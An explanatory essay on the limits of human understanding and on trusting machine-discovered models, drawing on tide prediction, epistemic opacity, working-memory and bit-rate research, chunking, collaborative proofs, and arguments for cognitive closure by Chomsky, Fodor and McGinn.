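# Can humans understand theories too complex for the human mind, and when should they trust models that machines discover?

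## What the question asks

Philosophers of science, and more recently mathematicians and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), ask whether people can understand a theory that is too large or too strange for any human mind to hold, and what could justify relying on such a theory if they cannot. Climate scientists, for example, already work with computer models that perform far more calculations than anyone could follow. They can test such a model against past records, use it, and describe in outline what it does, but none of them could hold all of it in mind at once, so one can ask in what sense they understand it.

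The answer depends heavily on what "understand" means. *Cognitive capacity* is what one unaided human mind can hold, relate and process in a given time, and the claim that human understanding exceeds it can be read in two ways. On a generous reading, people do understand more than one unaided mind can hold, because they write things down, divide the work among specialists and use computers. On a sceptical reading, they only believe they understand, because they have a picture or a vocabulary that feels like a grasp of the theory but can't say what the theory implies. Both can be true, even of one person. An engineer may understand a bridge with the help of her drawings and software, and wrongly think she also understands inflation. Testing the generous reading requires showing what people can do with a theory when they have their usual aids, while testing the sceptical one requires finding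 cases where people feel they understand a theory but can't use it.

### Four ways to know the tides

Ocean tides make the distinctions easier to see because people have long had the theory of tides in several forms. The form most people meet at school is a drawing. In it, the moon's gravity pulls the ocean into two bulges, one facing the moon and one on the far side, and the earth turns beneath them, so a person on the shore passes through two high tides a day. *The Equilibrium Theory of Tides*, from the Virginia Institute of Marine Science (VIMS), traces the idea to Newton's *Principia* and says it has lasted in textbooks because it is easy to explain with pictures. The drawing explains why two high and two low waters occur every 24 hours and 50 minutes, and why tides are larger at new and full moon.

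The drawing also misleads. Continents block any bulge that might travel round the globe, and the water takes time to respond to the pull. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, a tidal wave in an ocean 5.5 kilometres deep can travel at about 230 metres a second at most, while the point beneath the moon moves along the equator at nearly twice that speed. A visitor who trusts the drawing and expects high water when the moon is overhead will be wrong at many harbours. This is *fuzzy understanding*, a rough picture of a theory, often built on metaphor, from which a person cannot derive the theory's predictions. The visitor knows the rhythm of the tides but cannot use it to work out the time or height of high water at any particular port.

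An oceanographer thinks about basins instead. Coasts reflect the water between them, and the earth's rotation deflects its flow. *Dynamic Tides*, from VIMS, explains that the tide in many basins therefore travels around the edge, while the level at a point near the middle stays constant. Someone who understands this can look at a chart and form sensible expectations before calculating anything. The Bay of Fundy in eastern Canada is the standard example. Its shape gives the water in it a natural period of about 12.5 hours, according to the University of Wisconsin slides, and the main lunar tide returns every 12 hours and 25 minutes. The tide therefore arrives almost in step with the sloshing and builds it up, as well-timed pushes do with a swing. So the oceanographer expects very large tides there, and would expect a dam that shortened the bay to change them. She has a *working grasp* of the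 theory, meaning that she can foresee what it implies in new cases without exact calculation.

The printed tide table comes from neither the drawing nor her judgement. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) explains in *Prediction of the Tides* that nobody can feasibly predict tides from the positions of the moon and sun alone, because the local influences are uncertain and in some cases completely unknown. Its method is partly empirical. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* gives the formula for the height *h* of the water at time *t*:

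*h* = *H*₀ + Σ *f* *H* cos[*a* *t* + (*V*₀ + *u*) − *K*]

Here *H*₀ is the mean water level, and the sum normally includes 37 cosine curves, one for each of the most important periodic motions of the earth, moon and sun. Astronomy supplies each curve's speed *a*, its starting position *V*₀ + *u* and a correction *f* for the year. Each curve's average size *H* and delay *K* come from measurements at the port itself. These require at least thirty days of readings. A year of readings allows analysts to observe all 37 components directly, and the most accurate predictions require at least 18.6 years, the length of a full tidal cycle. A clerk who had never thought about the moon could then add up the curves and produce the same tide table that anglers buy. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Tide Prediction* lists bait-and-tackle stores among the places that sell these tables.

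The clerk has *predictive reproduction*, the ability to produce a theory's correct predictions by any procedure, whether or not he understands why they hold. He predicts more accurately than the oceanographer at every port in the tables. But for a bay where nobody has installed a gauge, he has no sizes and delays to put into the formula, while she can still tell a ship's captain something useful.

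Ocean Motion's *Observing and Predicting Tides* plots the predicted water level at Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts, against the level recorded by a gauge, and the curves match well. *Verification* means establishing that a result is correct, which need not show why it is. The gauge reading verifies the table in this sense for the hours it covers. The lack of an explanation matters most when the curves diverge. NOAA predictions leave out storm surge and sea level rise, so a large gap may be due to a faulty table or just a gale. The oceanographer can usually tell which, but the clerk cannot tell from his arithmetic.

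### Epistemic opacity

A patient person can add 37 cosines by hand and check every line, but no one could do the same for most scientific computing. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008), supplied the terms that later writers have used for this difference. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly all the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

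The weaker condition is common and can be remedied. A tide table is opaque to the sailor who has just bought it, but a few evenings with NOAA's manuals would change that. A large simulation is essentially opaque to everyone, because its computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Humphreys distinguishes this from the familiar case where scientists divide a task so that no one of them understands all of it. In a big collaboration, at least one person has worked through each piece, but nobody has worked through most steps of a simulation.

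From this he draws what he calls the *anthropocentric predicament*, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that "transcend our own abilities". Earlier scientists also had to see the world from a human standpoint, but their equations and diagrams only had to suit human minds. A simulation has to suit the machine as well. Humphreys confines himself to a "hybrid scenario", in which machines do part of the science and people still have to deal with the results. He leaves aside a fully automated science, in which human abilities would no longer matter.

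His question combines two separate tasks, understanding a method and evaluating it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. The sailor trusts the tide table this way, as most people trust a thermometer. If the argument holds generally, the predicament is milder than it sounds, because people could still evaluate methods they no longer understood. How far it holds depends on whether people have something like a tide gauge to check a method's results against.

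In *Opacity thought through*, Claus Beisbart (2021) argues that this definition runs into trouble over which elements of a computation count as relevant. If they are large steps, such as the complete state of a simulated atmosphere at each moment, there are few enough for a scientist to inspect, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, no one could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters, just as it is doubtful that an astronomer needs to know every detail of a telescope. Beisbart proposes to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition includes understanding, which Humphreys's leaves out. The addition seems right, because a person might check every line of a long calculation, find no error, and still have no idea why the answer came out as it did.

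People also disagree about how new this opacity is. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have long recognised opaque processes in nature, in society and in their own heads. For centuries they used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end anyone could see but whose middle nobody could. This is a fair objection to the claim that opacity began with the computer, but Humphreys makes the narrower claim that parts of scientists' own reasoning became opaque. Before the 1940s, he writes, theoretical science had no way to automate the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to people.

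### Where the worry came from

People suspected that reality may exceed the human mind before there were electronic computers. In the 1920s the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined the science that other animals would build. His barnacles, fixed to a rock, can touch only what their arms reach, and they see everything beyond as a flat "vision". The cleverest of them compare the directions in which neighbours see the same vision, calculate a third coordinate from the differences, and discover that a vision becomes touchable when that coordinate falls to zero. They can predict what they will be able to touch, but little more, because no barnacle can imagine a third dimension and established opinion among them denies that one exists. Haldane thought humans were only slightly freer than barnacles, and suspected that the universe was "queerer than we can suppose".

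Half a century later, the linguist Noam Chomsky separated "problems", which seem to be within reach of concepts that people understand moderately well, from "mysteries", which remain as obscure as ever. The strongest version of the idea is *cognitive closure*, in which a mind cannot, even in principle, form or grasp the concepts a true theory needs.

The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, suggests that physical reality may involve concepts of which people are no more aware than a monkey is of Darwinism. He has what he calls a hunch that science may first meet its limit in very complex systems, including the brain. He argues from the difference between computing something and having an "insightful comprehension" of it. A few lines of code define the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern, and a modest computer can plot it,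 but nobody who has only the code can picture the result as one pictures a square. The example shows that an unaided mind can have a rule without grasping its consequences. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because once the computer has drawn the pattern, anyone can look at it, zoom in and begin to learn its features.

These writers were speculating about theories that nobody possessed. Computers have since begun to produce *machine-discovered models*, meaning theories, proofs, designs or trained networks that a computer search found and no person devised. A 2013 essay in Slate described a program called Eureqa, which searches data for equations and had found some that worked but that no one really understood. The essay cites the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who had warned of an "end of insight". Machines now do much more of the work. *Quo Vadis?* (Petr Jedlička, 2026) describes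 research in which the scientist does little more than set the objective, prompt the AI system and supervise it. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while still looking forward to an explanation of the proof's ideas (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares the position science may be approaching to that of a grandmaster with a chess engine. The grandmaster cannot always explain the engine's move, but trusts it because the engine wins. Scientists might likewise come to hold theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human understands. Jeannot's objection is as much practical as philosophical, because people who cannot follow a theory cannot easily argue about it, extend it or know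 when it fails. Trust is easier to justify in chess, where every game ends with an indisputable result, so people can soon identify a bad engine. A theory about the climate in eighty years cannot be tested so quickly.

### Why the parameters are not enough

Many machine-discovered models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable parameters, called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. In training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, so nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network works. People can read every weight, but the values don't show what each one is for.

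Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. The trained network, however, has millions of weights. Its makers can inspect any of them and run any experiment they like, but they cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote that they knew the mathematics of a trained network exactly but did not know "why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Anyone with the weights and a computer is in the same position as the clerk in the tide example. They can reproduce every output but may be unable to predict the next one without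 doing the calculation.

Lillicrap and Kording find it reassuring that people understand the training code. But *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns, because training is a complex process in which small differences at the start can grow and each change feeds back into the next.

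Researchers have managed to understand some small networks. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how a team trained one on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and then worked out what it had learned. The team found Fourier structure in the network, the mathematics of building a pattern out of waves, rather than memorised answers. They could decode it only because they could already recognise that structure, and nobody yet has a comparable set of concepts to look for in the largest AI systems.

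## What one mind can hold, and how people get round the limit

How much a person can understand depends on what they already know as well as on how much they can keep in mind at once. The team that decoded the modular-arithmetic network, for example, had learned about Fourier structure long before they looked inside it. Psychologists have been trying since the 1950s to measure the two factors separately, which is hard to do.

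### Items and relations

The psychologist George Miller set out the problem in 1956 in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. He measured information in bits, where one bit is what a person gains by learning which of two equally likely things has happened. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. People can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, or about 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they should manage only two or three random words. But in an experiment by Hayes that Miller describes, people could repeat about nine binary digits (0s and 1s), which carry 9 bits, and about five words, which carry about 50. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. He called these items *chunks*.

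People who try to remember a list usually group parts of it, so it is hard to tell how many chunks they are holding. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected experiments that made grouping difficult. Some experimenters flashed a large array too briefly for anyone to organise it, and others had people repeat a single word throughout so that they couldn't rehearse. Under these conditions, people remembered about four chunks on average. In Cowan's example of chunking, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

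Cowan lists seven views that compete with his. Some psychologists still accept Miller's limit of seven, some think the limit arises because memories fade with time rather than because room runs out, and some doubt that one number applies to every task. But an unaided person could not keep a hundred unrelated facts in mind under any of these views.

To understand a theory, a person also has to relate its parts to one another. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using graphs of invented data on everyday topics such as cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. That is an interaction between two variables, because the effect of one depends on the other. If icing changes the size of that difference, the interaction involves three variables. The problems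 went up to five. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students with experience of reading such data. They had to complete a verbal description to match the bar graphs beside it.

Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and at five they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that participants facing four variables said things like "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

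To control for the sheer amount of information, the researchers compared one three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems that had the same number of bars and about as much text. The main difference was how many variables people had to consider together. A study of thirty people and one kind of puzzle can't establish a universal limit of four. The puzzle was strikingly small, since five yes-or-no variables give only 32 bars. A statistician with a pencil can find the five-way interaction by subtracting the bars in pairs, writing down the differences, and then subtracting those. So people can fail to grasp something very small when they have to consider all its parts together, but they can often work it out if they don't have to do it all in their heads.

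### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, looked at speed instead of storage. For each of a dozen activities, they estimated how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that didn't matter to the task. An expert typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. Meister put it more simply to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is roughly 2¹⁰.

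| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits after 5 minutes of viewing | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
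| Reading English | Earlier measurements of readers | 28–45 |

The light-sensitive cells of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain uses roughly one bit in every 100 million that reach it. Zheng and Meister say nobody has a good explanation for this. They also point out that people seem to follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

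The rates in the table vary by a factor of nine, so "10 bits" is only a rough figure. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates the high-level control of decisions at 3 to 4 bits a second. The result also depends on which differences the task counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing another key counts as information for a typist, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not, because the text comes out the same, though a harder press would count for a pianist.

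*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a different objection, from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Counting what it takes to walk or recover from a stumble would add a great many bits. But Sauerbrei told the New York Times that he found the argument for the limit "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024).

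People might also learn a lot without noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the kittens' visual brain areas partly reorganised to suit. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning that fact perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good answer for general statistics of that kind, but it is less convincing for skills such as recognising faces, where people learn thousands of particular things.

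If the limit lies in thinking, a faster connection to a computer won't remove it. Elon Musk has promoted brain implants as a way to communicate with computers faster than fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through one at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

### A lifetime against a trillion parameters

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years has about 1.7 billion waking seconds and, at 10 bits a second, takes in about 17 billion bits. An AI model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, contains 8 trillion bits, nearly 500 times as many. Taking them in at that rate would require about 38,000 years. The obstacle is the speed of intake, since in theory the brain could store that many bits. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would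 take up to 500 trillion bits, although they think the brain needs only a tiny part of that capacity.

So nobody will ever memorise such a model, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could understand it, because the number of bits in a thing is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. A table of a million square roots has a great many digits, but a schoolchild can grasp the rule behind it. The modular-arithmetic network had far more weights than anyone would want to memorise, yet the researchers who worked out what it did could describe it in a few sentences. And trained people could not take in Halford's 32 bars, even though they contain very little information.

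A count of bits also leaves out what the listener already knows. An engineer can tell a colleague in two seconds that a bridge is resonating, and the colleague can then predict a good deal about the bridge because she spent years learning what resonance implies. If a trillion-parameter model can be described using concepts people know or could learn, 17 billion bits may be more than enough. Without such a description, reading faster would hardly help.

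### Chunking

Miller called the basic trick *recoding*. A person groups the items, gives each group a name, remembers only the names, and expands them when needed. Few people could repeat 101000100111001110 after hearing it once. Split into threes, it becomes 101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110. Someone who knows binary can rename these groups to get 504716, which is shorter than a telephone number.

Miller reports an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught schemes like this to 20 people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. All of them improved, but less than expected from the arithmetic, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then practised until he could translate almost automatically, and could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

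Chess players acquire their chunks over years of play. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) compared three players, from a novice to a master. In one task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers noted each glance back at it. In the other, they saw a position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. Pieces that a player put down between two glances, or without a long pause, probably belonged to one chunk. After a single look at a position from a real game, the master replaced about 16 pieces and the novice about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, later research has found that masters do slightly better even with random positions, but the contrast with real positions is still large. The master's memory is not much bigger than anyone else's, but he sees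 a castled king and its usual defenders as one chunk rather than as six separate pieces.

Later experiments suggest that masters know some 50,000 such patterns. They recall mirror-image positions less well, which implies that each pattern is tied to a particular place on the board. It takes about 48 bits to specify five pieces, each one of 12 kinds and on one of 64 squares, so 50,000 patterns of that size come to about 2.4 million bits. At 10 bits a second, a person could take in that much in under 70 hours. Becoming a master takes years, so the rate of intake cannot be the main obstacle. The player also has to find out which patterns matter and what tends to follow from them.

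Scientists learn the patterns of their own fields in much the same way. Chunking will help people understand a machine-discovered model only if the model has recurring patterns that somebody can find and teach. Experimenters have begun to do this with ideas from chess engines.

### Notation and modules

Most people lose track if they try to multiply 47 by 36 in their heads. On paper, they can write 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then add the two to get 1,692. At each step they need to remember only a digit or two and perhaps a carry, because the rest is on the page. Xie and Alanwar quote the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that good notation works "by relieving the brain of all unnecessary work". They also describe the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. Pirahã speakers can match one large set of objects to another without error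 while both are in view, but they fail once they have to remember the quantity.

With enough paper and time, a person could carry out any calculation that a computer can. But they might still not understand the result, like the clerk with the tide formula. Notation helps people understand a problem when it shows the problem's structure as well as storing the intermediate steps.

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) treats place notation, the ordinary way of writing numbers, as a model for mathematics in general. Someone who counts with tally marks needs 999,999 strokes to write 999,999. If one new symbol stands for ten strokes, another for ten of those, and so on, any number *x* takes at most 9(⌊log₁₀ *x*⌋ + 1) symbols, which is nine for each of its digits. Writing 999,999 this way requires five new symbols and takes 54 symbols in total.

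Definitions and theorems save effort in a similar way. Once a mathematician has proved a result and named it, others can use the name without repeating the proof. The result becomes a *module*, a part that people can use by knowing what it does, without thinking about how it works inside. Aksenov and colleagues measured the effect in Mathlib, a library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean. The typical entry is roughly 50 to 120 tokens long (words and symbols, more or less), whether it rests on a few layers of earlier definitions or on 300. If someone replaced every name with its definition, down to the most basic terms, the length would roughly double with each layer. The longest entry would reach about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but mathematicians can read the original because they don't expand the names in it.

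That number overstates how much there is to learn, because the calculation counts a definition again every time it recurs. The library has fewer than half a million entries. People also wrote the library and divided it into parts of a convenient size, so we can't conclude from it that every true theorem can be divided this way. The mathematical models that Aksenov and colleagues study suggest that some can't. In these models, when the order of symbols matters and the strings follow no rule, even a large supply of new names lets people reach only a fixed multiple of the length they could reach before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) therefore proposes that AI systems exploring mathematics look for regions where nested definitions save a lot of space, because the results there are most likely to be possible to explain.

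Someone who uses a module without looking inside takes on any error in it, and may not know the conditions under which it stops working. An oceanographer who borrows a statistical routine can usually look inside if the results seem odd, but checking a module is harder when understanding it requires another profession's expertise.

### What a group can understand

People divide knowledge as well as labour. Xie and Alanwar cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's observation that a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" correctly, because others in the community can. This works less smoothly than speakers think. For common nouns such as "penguin", researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared theirs.

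Nielsen (2008), in *Science beyond individual understanding*, argues that some scientific results now depend on too many separate deep ideas for any one person to understand their full justification. He contrasts them with Edwin Hubble's discovery in the 1920s that the universe is expanding. Hubble needed an advanced telescope, an analysis of starlight and some of Einstein's physics, but one dedicated person could master all of it. Nielsen accepts that many people can understand what a modern result means. He also doesn't think that understanding its justification requires memorising routine detail. Nobody has memorised the human genome, for example, but some people understand every technique that scientists used to read it.

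Nielsen's example from mathematics is the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a system of symmetries, such as the ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. Mathematicians can build all the other finite groups from the finite simple groups, much as they build whole numbers from primes. The theorem sorts all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof runs to more than 10,000 pages. Nielsen counts about 500 journal articles, written by 100 mathematicians between 1955 and 1983.

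Any specialist can understand the theorem and use the list. It is harder to say whether the mathematicians as a group understood why the theorem was true. They announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a serious gap. One mathematician had written a long manuscript on a large class of cases, the "quasithin" groups, but never finished it, and others relied on that case being settled. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, in two volumes totalling about 1,300 pages. For some twenty years, then, the community seemed to have a complete justification, though part of it was unpublished and nobody knew it. In principle, any of them could have discovered this by asking who had checked the missing part.

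The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is a better case for group understanding. Before it had produced results, Nielsen predicted that when it found the Higgs particle, no one would be able to say "I understand how we discovered this", as Hubble could have about his own discovery. Physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs in 2012. Two collaborations of roughly 3,000 scientists each had built separate detectors and analysed their data separately. Some members knew the magnets, others the electronics or the statistics, and many knew the whole in outline. When a result looked wrong, they could find a colleague who could tell whether the fault lay in a cable or in the theory. Together they could answer new questions about the experiment that no member could have answered alone, which is close to what a working grasp requires.

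Philosophers disagree over whether to call this understanding. John Hardwig raised a related problem about knowledge in 1985, using a physics paper with 99 authors. He argued that since none of them had all the evidence, either a person can know something from evidence that only others have, or it is the group that knows. The first option is plausible for knowledge, since most people know that the earth orbits the sun because someone told them. It is less plausible for understanding, because a person can learn from an expert that a theorem is true without understanding why.

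On a *summative* view, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. This implies that no person or group understands how physicists found the Higgs particle, which seems odd because the collaborations could explain any part of the work. On a *non-summative* view, a group can understand something that none of its members does, provided that they combine what they know in the right way. It is hard to say what the right way is. Collecting the knowledge in one place isn't enough, since nobody thinks that a library understands physics. Critics therefore insist that someone has to understand how the pieces of knowledge fit together.

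Much of this dispute is about what "understanding" means. The practical question is whether a group's members can combine their knowledge to answer a question that none of them had considered. The physicists did so repeatedly. The group theorists could for most purposes, but for two decades they couldn't have defended the whole proof against a determined critic. Group understanding therefore seems possible, but it depends on members knowing enough of each other's work to question one another.

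Nielsen himself worries about how reliable large collaborations are. He compares them with markets, in which prices combine what millions of people know about the supply of bread although nobody is in charge of it. If those people share a mistake, prices reflect the mistake, and the market eventually crashes. Nielsen doubts that peer review and repeated experiments will catch errors as well once experiments are expensive and no reviewer understands the whole. He also expects computers to contribute ideas, not just routine checking, so that a scientist might say "my computer and I" understand a discovery together. That would be a larger change than adding colleagues, because it would introduce the opacity that Humphreys found in simulations.

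A group can also lose what it knows as its members retire and die. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the classification, died in 1992. He, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun to rewrite the proof in a single series of books, and new volumes were still appearing three decades after his death. The original articles remain, but an article leaves out much of what its author knew, such as which approaches failed. If the last people who can follow the proof die without teaching anyone, mathematicians will still be able to use the theorem, but they would struggle to repair the proof if somebody found another gap.

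Better records would help somewhat. Xie and Alanwar describe research packages for AI agents that keep the failed attempts and raw evidence that papers omit. In tests, these packages raised accuracy in answering questions about research from 72.4% to 93.7%, but raised success in reproducing the work only from 57.4% to 64.4%. Mathematicians could go further and store every step of a proof in a library such as Mathlib, where a computer could recheck it at any time. A later reader would then know that the proof was correct, but would still have to work out why it worked, perhaps with nobody left to ask.

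## The argument that some theories lie beyond every human

Paper, colleagues and computers help people who are short of memory or time. It is less clear that they help someone who lacks a concept. More practice won't teach a rat what a prime number is, and several philosophers have argued that humans are in the rat's position with respect to some true theories. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

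1. Human minds are finite, and they evolved to deal with practical problems such as finding food and getting along with other people.
2. The structure that allows a mind to form some concepts prevents it from forming others.
3. Every other species has limits of this kind, and its members cannot notice them.
4. Nothing guarantees that every true theory uses only concepts that humans can form.
5. So some true theories probably need concepts or intuitions that no human can form.

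The first four statements don't strictly imply the fifth. A limited set of elements can produce unlimited combinations, as ten digits are enough to write every whole number. Someone could therefore accept that human minds have a fixed structure and still hold that they can form the concepts needed for every true theory.

### Limits that come with any mind

In his *Dewey Lectures*, Chomsky (2014) calls his distinction between problems and mysteries a truism. He draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued that endless hypotheses fit any set of observations, so scientists would never reach a correct one if their minds didn't restrict them to a small number of "admissible" ones. But a restriction that lets people find some theories must also prevent them from finding others. Chomsky applies this to questions too, suggesting that a mind with a different structure might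 recognise the right question where no human would.

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, a talk at the Vatican, Chomsky (2014) compared the mind with the rest of the body. The genes that give a human embryo arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Rats can't learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however long they train, and humans can't navigate as ants and bees do. The comparison makes it very plausible that human minds have limits, but some limits don't matter much. People fly in aircraft despite having no wings, and Chomsky himself says that they can sometimes match the insects' navigation by using instruments.

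Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Galileo and his successors held that people understood a natural process only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that pushed on one another. But in Newton's theory, the sun pulls on the earth across empty space. Newton thought this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and the philosopher John Locke found it inconceivable. According to Chomsky, physicists never solved this problem as Newton's contemporaries posed it, but stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

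Einstein's theory of gravity later replaced the instantaneous pull across empty space with curved spacetime, which is no easier to picture. The example shows that people failed to find an explanation that felt natural to them, which is perhaps less than Chomsky wants it to show. They still found a theory, which schoolchildren now learn even though Newton thought it absurd.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a more general thesis, which he called *epistemic boundedness*. It is the idea that there are "endogenously determined constraints" on the problems humans can solve, and hence on what they can know (Fodor, 1983). Endogenous constraints are built in, rather than due to bad luck or poor equipment. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) explain in *The end of science?* that Fodor's argument doesn't depend on evolution. The structure of any finite thinking system determines what it can represent,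 so there will be thoughts it is "unequipped to think". An engineered mind would have limits for the same reason, although they might be different from ours.

Critics reply that people acquire many concepts by deferring to experts or instruments. A mind might in this way acquire concepts it could not have built by itself, as with Putnam's elms. This weakens the claim that built-in structure determines which concepts people can have. But people often have little understanding of the concepts they borrow, and if a theory lies beyond every human, there is no human expert to defer to.

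### Why McGinn thinks consciousness is closed to humans

Chomsky and Fodor argue that human understanding has limits somewhere. The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to locate one in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He coined the term "cognitive closure" and applies it to individual properties of the world as well as to theories.

McGinn thinks some natural property of brains must explain how they produce conscious experience, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. He calls this property P and asks how anyone could form a concept of it.

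People know by introspection that they are in pain, but not how the pain depends on their nerve cells, and McGinn thinks no amount of careful attention would reveal this. He doubts that studying the brain would reveal it either. The senses present things as having shapes, sizes and positions in space. He invites readers to imagine a feature of that kind that would make it clear why a brain is conscious, and he doesn't believe they can.

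That leaves inference, which scientists have used to discover many things they could not see. McGinn relies on a "principle of homogeneity", which says that the concepts people infer resemble what they observed. For example, people formed the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller objects of the same general kind as those they could see. He argues that people need only physical concepts to explain physical observations, so a scientist who starts from observations of the brain will never have a reason to introduce P.

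McGinn adds an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. A general theory of how brains produce experience would cover the bat's brain, and anyone who understood that part of the theory would grasp what the bat's experience is like. But people can't form a concept of that experience because they have never had one like it. At best, then, they could have a theory of how human brains produce human experience.

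McGinn attributes this limit to how people form concepts, not to a lack of intelligence. He thinks that descendants with much larger brains would fail too if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that thought about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might solve the problem easily.

McGinn's claim about inference looks like the weakest step in his argument. Brain scans alone might never lead a scientist to think of consciousness, but a surgeon can also stimulate part of a patient's brain and ask what she feels, so the data include reports of experience from the start. A theory that had to explain both kinds of data might need concepts that neither kind would require alone. McGinn's own example of Locke also counts against him. Locke thought that the true science of matter was permanently out of reach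 because people's ideas of matter came from their senses, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu agrees that a problem could have a natural solution that humans cannot find. But he argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking humans can't find it conflict with the claim that the solution is natural. If P is not spatial, cannot be perceived, and is not needed to explain anything physical, it isn't obvious what makes it a natural property like any other.

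Fodor shared McGinn's belief in built-in limits but had a different complaint. Reviewing McGinn in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*), he wrote that pessimists can point to a long record of failure, and optimists to problems that looked hopeless but were solved once somebody had a good idea, though nobody had yet had one about consciousness. But he saw little comfort in an explanation that only God could understand, because people's only substantive notion of explanation is explanation for people.

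That seems too strong as a general rule. Electrons explain lightning even though monkeys will never understand them. But humans do understand that explanation. When no known mind understands a supposed explanation, the only reason to believe it exists is a general conviction that nature contains no miracles.

### Imagining a thing and representing it

Boudry and colleagues think McGinn and Chomsky conflate two kinds of failure. Under *representational closure*, people cannot form an accurate theory of some part of the world. Under *imaginative closure*, they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

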